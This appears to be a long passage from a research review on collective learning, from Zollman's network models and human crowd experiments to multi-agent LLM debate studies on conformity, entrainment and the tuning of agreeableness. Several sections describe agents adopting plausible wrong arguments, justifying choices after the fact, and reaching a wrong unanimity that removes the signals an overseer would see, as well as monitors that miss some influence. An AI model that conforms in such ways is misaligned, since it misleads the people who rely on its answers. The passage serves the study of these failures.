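The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this episode to motivate a 2010 model of scientific communities. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) counts his models among the earliest and most influential of their kind. Each simulated scientist chooses between two methods, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. The scientists start with random beliefs that carry no more weight than a few trials. In every round, each scientist tries the method they currently think is better 1,000 times, sees the results of the colleagues they are in contact with, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

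The two methods are so similar that after 1,000 trials of each, the worse one is ahead about 47% of the time. A run of bad luck can therefore lead everyone to drop the better method. Once nobody uses it, there are no new results to correct the mistake.

In Zollman's model, scientists reached the right consensus more often in a ring, where each sees only two neighbours' results, than in a complete network, where each sees everyone's. Misleading results reach fewer scientists at once in the ring, so someone is more likely to keep testing the better method.

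Strong initial beliefs have a similar effect. Suppose two scientists both expect the better method to succeed 52% of the time and the worse one 50%, but the first scientist's belief carries the weight of 4 earlier trials and the second's carries the weight of 5,000. Both then see the better method succeed in only 470 of 1,000 trials. The first scientist's estimate falls to 47.0%, below the 50% expected of the other method, so that scientist switches. The second's falls only to 51.2%, so the second scientist keeps testing the better method.

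Sparse communication is a disadvantage when members are stubborn. When Zollman gave his scientists very strong initial beliefs, the complete network became the most reliable, and many more of the sparse networks failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. A scientist in a ring who strongly believes that the better method is inferior gets no evidence against that belief if both neighbours also use the worse one. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, which lasts long enough to keep it from dropping a good option too early but not so long that it never agrees.

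Zollman's stubborn scientists produce results that the group would otherwise lack, whereas the members of a Friedkin-Johnsen group only redistribute the opinions they started with. This difference explains why stubbornness can help in Zollman's model even though making everyone equally stubborn leaves the average belief unchanged in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving a group's solutions, including sparse networks, individual inertia and errors in transmission, work through transient diversity. A coordinator can also assign members to test different options, much as a research funder does, which provides some of this benefit without making anyone stubborn.

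Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, use a version of the model in which agents share every result with the whole group but resist results that surprise them. An agent always learns from its own trials. It accepts another agent's results with probability

λᵗ,

where λ is the probability it would have given to exactly those results and t is the strength of its confirmation bias. At t = 0 it accepts everything.

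Any exact number of successes in 1,000 trials is improbable, so this rule also blocks much unsurprising evidence. If an agent is practically certain that a method works 50% of the time, the most likely result, 500 successes, has a probability of about 2.5%. At t = 0.25, the agent accepts that result 40% of the time and a result two standard deviations away 24% of the time. At t = 0.75, it accepts them 6% and 1.4% of the time. The bias therefore works partly by reducing communication in general.

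Groups reached the right consensus more often as t rose from 0 to 0.75, but they took longer to agree. Every unbiased group agreed within 10,000 rounds, while some groups at t = 0.75 had not agreed after 30,000. The gain in accuracy is small on easy problems, where nearly all unbiased groups find the better option.

Confirmation bias doesn't start to hurt at any particular value of t. As long as agents have some chance of accepting any result, the group eventually agrees. In other simulations, Gabriel and O'Connor made agents ignore every result whose probability fell below a cutoff. Some groups then split permanently, because agents who preferred the worse method dismissed all the data that could have changed their minds. A low cutoff could still help slightly, but with higher cutoffs, fewer groups reached the right consensus and fewer individuals held the right belief.

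### Sincere and assigned dissent

The holdouts in these simulations believe in the option they are testing. Organisations often try to get the benefits of disagreement by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority whatever they think themselves. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, ran two experiments to test whether this works as well as sincere dissent.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the first experiment. Groups of four, separated by partitions and communicating by computer, discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive. Every participant favoured a sum below $150,000. The messages from the other three members were scripted, and in two of the conditions one of these members argued for a high sum. In one, participants believed this was the member's real opinion, and in the other, they believed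 the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter later listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who faced the devil's advocate read the same arguments but listed more thoughts in favour of their original position.

In the second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, varied what participants knew about the advocate. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same dissenting comments in each of four conditions:

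- The dissenter was sincere.
- The dissenter was a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown.
- The dissenter was a devil's advocate known to disagree with the comments.
- The dissenter was a devil's advocate known to agree with them.

Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. Even an advocate who openly believed their own arguments did not have this effect.

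Since the words were identical, the difference must come from what participants thought the dissenter was doing. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a role because they cannot hope to change that person's position. Both experiments measured the range of people's thinking, not whether a group reached a correct answer. They also leave open whether assigned opponents can help a separate judge who has no position to defend.

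### When shared estimates improve and when they only converge

Experiments on numerical estimates test accuracy more directly, and the results of two of the best known seem to conflict. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) recruited 144 students in Zurich for twelve sessions of twelve people. Each student estimated the answers to six questions about geography and crime, five times each, and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, students saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's individual estimates on another two, and no one else's estimates on the remaining two.

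Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread of estimates without significantly reducing the group's error. Students also became more confident as their answers converged. This outcome need not mean that individuals learned nothing, because for any set of estimates

squared error of the group average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates.

If the variance falls while the group's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 100 and 150, for an average of 110. If each moves halfway to the average, their guesses become 95, 105 and 130. The members' average squared error falls from 967 to 317, while the average guess is still 110.

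An outside observer is nevertheless worse off. The true value was well inside the original range of guesses but is now close to the lower end of the new range. After another round, the guesses would be 102.5, 107.5 and 120, and the range would no longer include the true value. An observer who treats close agreement as a sign of precision would become more confident as the group's answers became less informative.

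Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reported better results. In each of 13 trials, a network of 40 people estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. They saw their neighbours' average answer, could revise their own twice, and were paid for accuracy. Where everyone had four neighbours, the spread of answers fell from 0.96 to 0.55 standard deviations, and the error of the group average fell from 0.70 to 0.62, with improvement in 12 of the 13 trials. The study also tested star-shaped networks, where one central person saw the average of everyone else's answers and the others saw only that person's answer. Group estimates became less accurate in these networks, according to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*

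The shape of the network cannot fully explain the difference between the two studies, because nobody in Lorenz's sessions had a privileged position either. The results also differ less than they first appear to, since group error fell slightly in Lorenz's study too, especially when students saw the average. With twelve people per session, the data may have been too noisy to detect a gain as small as the 11% that Becker and colleagues found.

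The starting estimates probably matter as well. Most of Lorenz's students guessed far too low, while a few guessed enormously high. When they estimated the population density of Switzerland, which was 184 people per square kilometre, the median guess was 130 and the average was 2,644. A student with a typical guess would improve by moving slightly towards that average but would overshoot badly by moving far. In a reanalysis of four experiments, Almaatouq and colleagues found that groups did better with concentrated influence when a few extreme guesses dominated the distribution, and better with evenly spread influence otherwise. A few extreme guesses can badly distort a simple average, but the one person whom everyone follows is unlikely to have made one of them.

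Becker and colleagues also measured whether people with larger errors revised their estimates more. The correlation between error and revision was positive, at 0.47 in one group and only 0.06 in another. The more accurate members were somewhat more stubborn, which is the condition under which averaging opinions can improve the group's estimate. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) attributes much of the confusion in this field to the assumption that social influence is either always helpful or always harmful.

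### One hiring task for people, Bayesian agents and language models

Most of this research is on either people or simulated agents, but Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, gave the same kind of task to people, simulated agents and language models. Ten managers repeatedly hired from ten groups of candidates and saw after each hire whether it succeeded. Some managers learned only from their own hires, while others also saw every choice and outcome in their network. The task had two versions, one in which all ten groups were equally productive and one in which a single group was more productive than the rest.

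The Bayesian agents used Thompson sampling, a rule that chooses each option with roughly the estimated probability that it is the best. The language-model agents ran on GPT-4o, and a program summarised past results for them because the model was poor at numerical inference. The human managers came from a pool of 2,000 online participants, who earned bonuses for successful hires.

| Managers | Rounds | Extra reward from sharing when one group was best | Hiring with sharing when all groups were equal |
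|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 1,000 | 2.1% | A few groups received over half of all hires |
| GPT-4o agents | 200 | 4.75% | One group received about 80% of hires |
| People | 50 | 17.0% | One group received over half of final-round hires in more than 78% of trials |

Sharing helped all three kinds of manager find the best group when there was one. The sizes of these gains can't be compared, because finding the best group early matters more in a game of 50 rounds than in one of 1,000. When the groups were equal, sharing made hiring far more concentrated. GPT-4o managers working alone gave each group between 5% and 15% of hires.

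The mechanism resembles the one in Zollman's model. A few early successes make one group look better, so everyone hires from it and the other groups get few chances to correct the impression. The managers agree on the basis of real evidence, without hiding information or copying colleagues for no reason, but they stop collecting evidence too soon to learn that the groups are equal. Gao and Bai found that making agents explore more or start with optimistic beliefs about every group reduced the concentration but did not eliminate it.

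When the groups were equal, the concentration did not reduce the Bayesian managers' hiring success, so the harm fell on the candidates they passed over. A later version, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, adds professional recruiters and reports the same pattern.

### What may not carry over to copies of one model

The scientists in Zollman's model begin with different beliefs, and stubbornness preserves those differences while the evidence accumulates. Copies of one AI model may all begin with the same wrong answer, and making them stubborn would then preserve the error. Assigning them to investigate different answers could create at least some variety.

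The benefit of transient diversity also depends on new evidence. Agents that run code, search documents or carry out experiments can produce it, so a holdout among them may find something useful. Agents debating a fixed exam question usually only read one another's responses. In that setting, holding out protects a correct minority from being talked out of its answer but adds no new evidence.

People's stubbornness can carry information because those who know more tend to revise their answers less, as in the networks that Becker and colleagues studied. An agent that holds firm because it was instructed to gives no such signal. If a designer makes every copy equally firm, the agents cannot use firmness to identify which of them is right.

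Disagreement between copies also means something different from disagreement between human peers. Two copies with identical prompts differ only because the model generates text with some randomness. If they give different answers, the model does not answer that question consistently, which is a good reason to be less confident in both answers.

Nemeth's results are harder to apply to AI agents because her participants knew who had been told to dissent. Agents in a debate often see only one another's text, so they may be unable to tell an assigned objection from a sincere one. The closest equivalent to a sincere dissenter is probably an agent whose round 0 answer differs from the others'. But copies of one model may all make the same mistake, leaving no such agent on the questions where dissent would be most valuable.

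## Experiments that trace why agents change their answers

### Consensus with nothing to be right about

Groups of AI agents can reach consensus on a question that has no right answer. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia asked up to 1,000 copies of a language model to choose between two options called "k" and "z". Half the agents started with each option. A program then picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents and their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier rounds, did not see its own previous choice, and had no instruction to agree with anyone. The program recorded the new choice and repeated the process with another agent.

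Nine of the ten models followed the same formula. Let m be the first option's lead, meaning its share of the group minus the other option's share. An agent chooses the first option with probability

½ × [1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the group supports k, so that m is 0.2. At β = 0.5, the agent chooses k 55% of the time and the majority tends to shrink. At β = 1, it chooses k 60% of the time, which leaves the split about where it was. At β = 3, it chooses k 77% of the time and the majority grows.

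Larger groups need a stronger majority force to reach complete consensus. Even when everyone else supports k, an agent picks z with probability 1 / (1 + e²ᵝ). At β = 2 this is 1.8%, so about 18 agents in a group of 1,000 would pick z each time everyone answered once. At β = 3.75, fewer than one would. The estimated group size limit for complete consensus was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, though the researchers ran GPT-4 Turbo only once at that size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study.

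This is pure entrainment, because the agents exchanged no reasons and neither option had any merits. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 agents is therefore no evidence in favour of k. But the result does not show that the same agents would give up an answer they had grounds for. Joining the majority is sensible when the options are equally good, as when people decide which side of a corridor to walk on. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, quotes De Marzo as saying that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. Models also differ when agreeing can mean giving up a preferred option. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), players with different preferences had to agree on a colour. Most open models reached consensus less often than people do and followed the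 majority less clearly.

A follow-up by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave the options meaning by testing nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. It found that the pull of the majority and the model's own leaning determined an agent's choice. Fifty copies of Gemma 3 27B consistently settled on renewable energy over fossil fuels, even when most of them started out favoring fossil fuels. When the copies started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they settled on self-identification, but when 90% started with biological sex classification, nearly every group settled on that instead, even though the experimenters had assigned the starting opinions arbitrarily. These questions have no answer key, so "misalignment" in the title means a consensus that goes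 against the model's leaning.

### Reconsidering with and without peers

Measuring whether peers improve an agent's answers takes questions with right answers and a no-peer control. Hao and colleagues gave 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, and 1,040 of these entered the analysis, giving 5,200 cases of one agent answering one question. In each case the agent reconsidered its round 0 answer under three separate conditions:

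- It saw only its own previous answer (the no-peer control).
- It also saw the answers of the four other agents.
- It saw their answers and the reasoning behind them.

Agents changed 37.0% of their answers in the no-peer control, 46.9% when they saw peers' answers and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. In 55% of the cases where an agent changed its answer after seeing its peers' answers, it had also changed in the control, though not always to the same answer. Comparing answers only before and after agents saw their peers' responses would therefore overstate how many changes the peers caused.

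To isolate the influence of peers, Hao and colleagues looked at the 3,277 cases in which the agent had kept its answer in the no-peer control. In 960 of these (29.3%), the agent adopted a peer's answer after seeing the others' choices, which led to 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 moves from one wrong answer to another. In another 487 cases, the agent kept its answer when it saw only peers' answers but adopted a peer's answer when it also saw their reasoning, which led to 146 corrections, 166 new errors and 175 moves between wrong answers.

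Whether an agent changed its answer depended heavily on how many of its four peers shared that answer. The table covers agents that had kept their answer in the no-peer control. The last two columns include only agents with a wrong answer and at least one peer with the right answer.

| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Right agents who adopted a wrong answer: answers only | The same, with reasoning | Wrong agents who adopted the right answer: answers only | The same, with reasoning |
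|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |

When an agent had the correct answer and no peer shared it, the agent almost always gave it up after reading the others' reasoning, although there were only 98 such cases. Agents rarely gave up a correct answer that three peers shared.

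Hao and colleagues calculated how often agents would change their answers if right and wrong agents had the same mix of allies. When agents saw only answers, 24.4% of right agents would adopt a wrong answer and 33.1% of wrong agents would adopt the right one. When they also saw reasoning, these figures would be 32.1% and 40.4%. Agents would thus still be somewhat more likely to adopt the right answer than a wrong one, which is necessary for exchange to raise accuracy. However, seeing reasoning increased both rates by between seven and eight points, so it made peers more persuasive without making agents more selective.

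Hao and colleagues also made up the peers' answers shown to 250 agents that were wrong. When none of the four peers was right, 5.6% of the agents ended with the right answer. This rose to 14.0% when one peer was right and the other three shared a wrong answer, 61.2% with two right peers, and 89.2% with three. A single right answer given without reasons therefore had little influence. In the actual debates, only 11.3% of the wrong agents that had kept their answer when alone faced a majority of right peers.

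The full exchange improved the group's decision no more than having the agents reconsider alone. A majority vote was right on 76.22% of all 4,900 questions in round 0, on 77.18% after agents saw one another's answers, and on 77.35% after they saw the reasoning too. It was also right on 77.35% when the agents reconsidered alone. The full exchange got 107 questions right that reconsidering alone got wrong, but the reverse was true of another 107, and the exchange used 57% more tokens. Individual accuracy on the disputed questions was higher with the full exchange, at 45.9% against 42.2%. One likely reason the vote did not benefit is that an agent joining an already correct majority raises individual accuracy without changing the vote.

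*The Cost of Consensus* reports a worse outcome when ten copies of a small model debate for three rounds. It adds a control in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, to check whether a longer prompt alone affects their answers. The table shows how often the group's vote was right.

| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
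| Arithmetic, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Exam questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Exam questions, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate scored below isolated revision in every row, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. On arithmetic, Qwen did better after reading about other problems than after reading its peers' work on the problem it was solving.

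Conformity can explain only some of these losses. On the exam questions, an average of 90.1% of Qwen agents gave the group's most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after revising alone, so debate made their answers more alike. On arithmetic, Ministral agents dropped a right answer 70.0% of the time after reading their peers' messages, but agreement within the group was lower after debate (42.3%) than after isolated revision (55.2%), so they were not converging on a shared answer. The peers' messages may have disrupted their calculations, especially since the program cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, which could remove essential steps.

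Showing Qwen agents fewer peers did not solve the problem. On arithmetic, they adopted the most common answer 69.4% of the time when they saw two peers and 73.4% of the time when they saw nine. In both cases, their accuracy was no higher than when they revised their answers alone.

### An instruction to think independently

Hao and colleagues also tried to make agents resist bad influence by adding an instruction to the prompt. They told each agent to re-examine the question first and not to switch answers merely because others had chosen differently. Agents were to switch only if they could name a concrete fault in their own answer and a reason why the alternative was better.

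The first test used the 1,466 cases in which the agent started with the right answer and kept it in the no-peer control. The researchers estimated which agents were most at risk of being misled. In the 294 cases with the highest risk, the instruction reduced harmful adoption from 52.7% to 39.1% and raised accuracy from 42.5% to 57.1%. It had no significant effect in a random group or in the group at lowest risk. But because every agent had started with the right answer, anything that made the agents keep their answers would have raised accuracy.

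A working system cannot select agents this way because it has no access to the correct answers. Hao and colleagues therefore predicted which agents would adopt a peer's answer from information available in round 0, such as how many peers agreed with the agent and how large the biggest opposing group was. Given one agent that would adopt a peer's answer and one that would not, their method ranked the first as more likely to switch 80% of the time. For predicting which agents would drop a right answer for a wrong one, the figure was 66%. The agents' stated confidence helped little because it averaged 99 out of 100 for right answers and 97 for wrong ones.

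The researchers then gave the instruction to the agents in the 1,040 cases where adoption was most likely. Harmful adoption fell by 1.4 percentage points, beneficial adoption by 2.1 and moves between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 2.0, so the instruction had no detectable effect on accuracy. The instruction told agents to respond only to good reasons, but it made them more reluctant to adopt any peer's answer. This is unsurprising, because an agent that has accepted a plausible bad argument can also name a concrete reason for switching.

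### How much independence remains after many rounds

Hao and colleagues studied a single exchange, while *Who Convinced Whom?* followed some debates for twelve rounds. Each group consisted of three copies of one model, either Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 4 E4B. In the control, called reflection, agents worked without peers for the same number of rounds. By the last round, 94% to 99% of the debating groups that had started divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflection groups.

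On the disputed questions with known answers, the effective number of independent voters among the three agents fell to between 1.02 and 1.07 after debate, so their final agreement was barely better evidence than one agent's answer. Under reflection, the effective number was between 1.70 and 2.10. By the formula for effective voters, the correlation between any two agents' scores was therefore between 0.90 and 0.97 after debate and between 0.21 and 0.38 under reflection.

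These figures are consistent with the agents agreeing for good reasons. If one agent finds a valid proof and the other two check and accept it, all three become right together, and their scores are just as closely correlated as they would be under entrainment. If every debate in a set ends in consensus, the effective number of voters is one, whether entrainment or sound argument produced the consensus.

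Wrong unanimity is a more direct sign of trouble. After three rounds, it was more common in debate than under reflection, by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. Debate raised majority accuracy above that of the round 0 vote by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma and by an inconclusive 0.5 points for Llama. Groups that went from a two-to-one split to unanimity settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. If that majority was wrong, the vote was still wrong, but there was no longer any disagreement that might have prompted an overseer to check the answer.

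### Shared answers with different reasons

Agents may also give the same answer for reasons that cannot all be true. *The Consistency Illusion* describes three agents that correctly recommend the drug atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but give incompatible accounts of how it works. A doctor who relied on their agreement might treat later patients incorrectly, even if the recommendation was right for this one.

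To measure such mismatches, the researchers split each agent's explanation into steps and matched each step with the closest one in another agent's explanation. One program scored how similar the matched steps were in meaning, and another flagged contradictions. The researchers tested three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B on about 1,000 medical questions and compared only agents that had given the majority answer.

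After one round of debate, the share of contradictory steps fell from 10.4% to 3.5% on one set of questions and from 14.4% to 5.4% on the other. Similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, also fell, from 0.801 to 0.787 on the first set and from 0.801 to 0.769 on the second. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 points on the first set and did not improve on the second. The agents seem to have removed conflicting claims without replacing them with a common explanation.

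The evidence for a fall in contradictions is weaker than it looks. On the first set, the share of questions with no majority answer rose from 0.4% to 15.2% after debate, and the measure of contradictions excludes these questions. They were probably the harder ones, where contradictions would be more common. When the researchers made the worst-case assumption about the excluded questions, contradictions were more frequent after debate than among agents that had never communicated. When they combined similarity and contradictions in a single score, agents that had debated scored about the same on the first set as agents that had never communicated, and slightly lower on the second.

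The researchers then required each agent to state a claim, name a medical fact that supported it, and say whether it agreed or disagreed with specific claims by its peers. Similarity rose to about 0.91 on both sets. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower than with standard debate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the extra similarity came from the shared format, but most of it remained after the researchers removed the labels for claims, facts and stances.

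Greater similarity is not always better, because agents score higher for copying one another's explanations than for reaching the same answer by two different valid routes. *The Consistency Illusion* classifies different, non-contradictory lines of reasoning as a severe failure, but an overseer might welcome them, since independent reasons support an answer more strongly than copied ones. Contradictory reasons are a better warning sign, because at least one agent must be mistaken.

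### Telling agreement from entrainment

When an agent changes its answer, it usually writes an explanation, but the explanation may not be what led it to change. *Who Convinced Whom?* tested this by making agents choose an option immediately after reading their peers' messages, before they had written any reasoning. It compared each choice with the answer the agent gave when it could reason first.

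When Qwen agents changed their answer, their immediate choice already matched the new answer 65.4% of the time in debate but only 22.3% of the time under reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. Replacing Qwen's reasoning with neutral filler of the same length left the difference intact. Replacing it with reasoning about another question nearly eliminated the difference, but mainly because the figure under reflection rose to 48.0%, which makes this control hard to interpret.

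An agent's written explanation is therefore often a justification for a choice it had already made. But the agent may still have responded to its peer's argument before choosing, because a language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. For example, an agent that has just read a short, decisive proof might reasonably answer at once.

Removing parts of a peer's message helps show what influenced an agent. When Qwen agents saw only the final answer of a peer who disagreed, the odds of choosing the peer's answer over their own typically rose by a factor of 1.8. When they saw only the peer's reasoning, without the line stating the final answer, the odds rose by a factor of 3.7. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, reasoning accounted for 69% of the two effects combined. This figure probably overstates the importance of the reasoning, because reasoning often reveals the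 conclusion even without the final line.

Hao and colleagues tested whether agents respond to the quality of a peer's reasoning or merely to its presence. A single peer supported a wrong answer in four ways. In the third, it offered a statement with no real argument, such as that the option fits the overall context of the question. In the fourth, it gave a plausible but mistaken argument about the question itself. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

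| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that the answer is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Empty reasoning | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer more often when empty reasoning accompanied it, which suggests entrainment. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it less often, which is consistent with checking the reasoning. All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when a plausible but wrong argument supported it. These adoption rates are much higher than ordinary debate would produce, because Hao and colleagues chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. The prompt also listed the right option as the agent's previous answer, although GPT-4o had given a wrong answer in nearly half the cases.

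The experiment shows that agents respond to the content of arguments, but it doesn't show whether they can tell good arguments from bad, because every argument supported a wrong answer. A fuller test would compare a sound argument for the right answer with a bad argument for a wrong one, matched in length and fluency. If agents adopted both answers equally often, their agreement would be little evidence that an answer is correct.

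Another approach isolates the effect of authorship by keeping the text the same and changing only its apparent author. *Who Convinced Whom?* did this by swapping the labels on an agent's own previous response and a peer's. Labelling a response as the agent's own raised the odds that the agent would choose its answer by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the response to another place in the prompt had almost no effect.

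However, an author's track record is legitimate evidence. In a further experiment, a peer's stated record on similar questions affected all three models more than whether the peer was described as a professor or an ordinary member of the public. A peer described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than one with no description. But the agents had no way to check whether the descriptions were true.

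Researchers can also trace influence inside a model by blocking its attention to peers' messages. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its prompt. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, this block removed all of the peers' measured influence in Llama and Gemma but only 80% of it in Qwen, which has other layers that carry information forward. A monitor that tracked only attention would miss the remaining influence in Qwen. Tracing how peers influenced an answer also does not show whether their influence was justified.

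The no-peer control also has weaknesses, because its result depends on the wording of the prompt and varies widely between models. On 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when Hao and colleagues asked it to "answer again" and 16.7% when they asked it to "reconsider". On the disputed exam questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without seeing peers' answers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Seeing peers' answers reduced Qwen3-Plus's changes to 47.8%.

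With only one no-peer run per agent, random variation can also look like peer influence. An agent may keep its answer in one run and change it in the next by chance. If its peers are copies of the same model, they probably alternate between the same few answers, so a random change will often match a peer's answer. Some of the 29.3% of stable agents that adopted a peer's answer may have switched for this reason. Repeating the control several times for each agent would show how many.

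Comparing right and wrong agents that have equal numbers of allies comes closest to testing whether exchange favours the truth. This requires an answer key, so designers can use it to evaluate a system in advance but not to judge a consensus on a question whose answer nobody knows. It also counts it as a success when an agent copies a right answer without understanding it. Designers would need to combine it with tests that vary the reasons given for an answer while keeping the number of supporters fixed.

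Most of this evidence comes from GPT-4o, released in 2024, or from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are far weaker than today's leading systems. The differences between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Flash suggest that adoption rates from one model don't reliably predict those of another. Most of the tasks were multiple-choice questions, where a program can easily check whether two agents agree and whether they are right. In open-ended work such as reviewing a software design, someone would first have to decide what counts as the same answer.

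## Experiments that make agents more or less willing to yield

Several groups of researchers made agents more or less willing to yield and compared their accuracy, because measuring how often agents change their answers does not show what would happen if they changed them less often. The simplest method is an instruction in the prompt. Hao and colleagues used one to encourage independent thinking, and it reduced both good and bad changes of answer. Training the model is another method, but it is more expensive.

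### Orders to agree or to oppose

In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the opposed debates of Liang and colleagues with GPT-3.5, calling the first debater the angel and its opponent the devil. The devil's prompt began "You disagree with my answer", and a judge chose between the two. On average across the study's datasets, the final answers were less accurate than the angel's first answers.

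A hypothetical case shows how this can happen. Suppose the angel is right on 60% of questions with four options, and the devil always picks at random from the three options the angel didn't choose. The devil is then right on a third of the questions the angel gets wrong, or 13% of all questions. A judge who chose between them at random would be right only 37% of the time. To match the angel's 60%, the judge would have to pick the right debater in 82% of the debates where one of them was right.

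Smit and colleagues then told the agents "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" and varied X. On 376 medical licensing questions, tuning X improved the angel-and-devil system by about 15% and the method of Du and colleagues by about 5%, but it hardly affected a third debate system. With X set to 90, the angel-and-devil system went from the worst method in the study to the best on a larger set of medical questions. This result is somewhat inflated, because the 376 questions used to choose the setting came from the same dataset. The setting also worked for GPT-4 but not for Mixtral 8x7B.

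The pattern reversed on 50 arithmetic questions whose intuitive answer is wrong, where the system did better when the devil disagreed more. Smit and colleagues suggest that disagreement made the debaters more likely to find the right answer. The format probably helped too, because they gave each question only two options. If the devil always disagrees on such a question, one of the debaters must be right, so the judge only has to choose correctly more than half the time to beat a single GPT-3.5 agent, which scored at most 50%. However, each question was worth two percentage points, so the reversal could depend on a few of them.

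An instruction like this controls how often an agent agrees, but not whether it agrees at the right times. The best value of X therefore depends on how often the other agent is right, which the designer of a working system usually does not know.

In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared Liang and colleagues' opposed debate method with Du and colleagues' cooperative one on a wider range of models. The table shows average accuracy on seven text-only tests.

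| Model | One agent | Vote among five samples | Cooperative debate | Opposed debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0% | 52.6% | 53.9% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| InternLM3 8B | 60.3% | 61.5% | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.2% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 61.1% |

The paper gives the last figure as 60.1%, but the seven scores behind it average 61.1%.

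Opposed debate scored below a single agent for every model. Cooperative debate beat the vote for four of the five models, but never by more than 1.3 points. Li and colleagues conclude that opposition harms stronger models less. The two Qwen models fit this conclusion, since the smaller one lost 12.9 points and the larger one lost 1.7. GPT-4o mini fits it less well, because it scored highest alone but lost 5.1 points, more than InternLM3. The two methods also differ in other ways, such as the number of debaters, so opposition may not explain the whole gap.

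### Eight levels of agreeableness

Most agents fall somewhere between contrarian and flatterer, so *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of attitudes using eight prompts. The first, for a "troublemaker", asks the agent to put accuracy first even if that means disagreeing. The eighth, for a "peacemaker", asks it to please the other agents even at the expense of accuracy. Pairs of agents then debated for five rounds, using every combination of the eight prompts and a neutral one.

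Yao and colleagues judged debates partly by a measure they call disagreement collapse. It covers debates in which the agents disagree in round 0 and at least one of them is right:

disagreement collapse rate = such debates that do not end with every agent right / all such debates.

Despite its name, the measure counts continued disagreement as collapse. Suppose 100 debates each begin with one right agent and one wrong one. If the right agent gives in 60 times and the wrong agent gives in 40 times, the rate is 60%. If both agents always keep their answers, the rate is 100%, although no agent has given up a right answer and an overseer can still see that the agents disagree. A high rate therefore does not by itself show that agents yield too easily.

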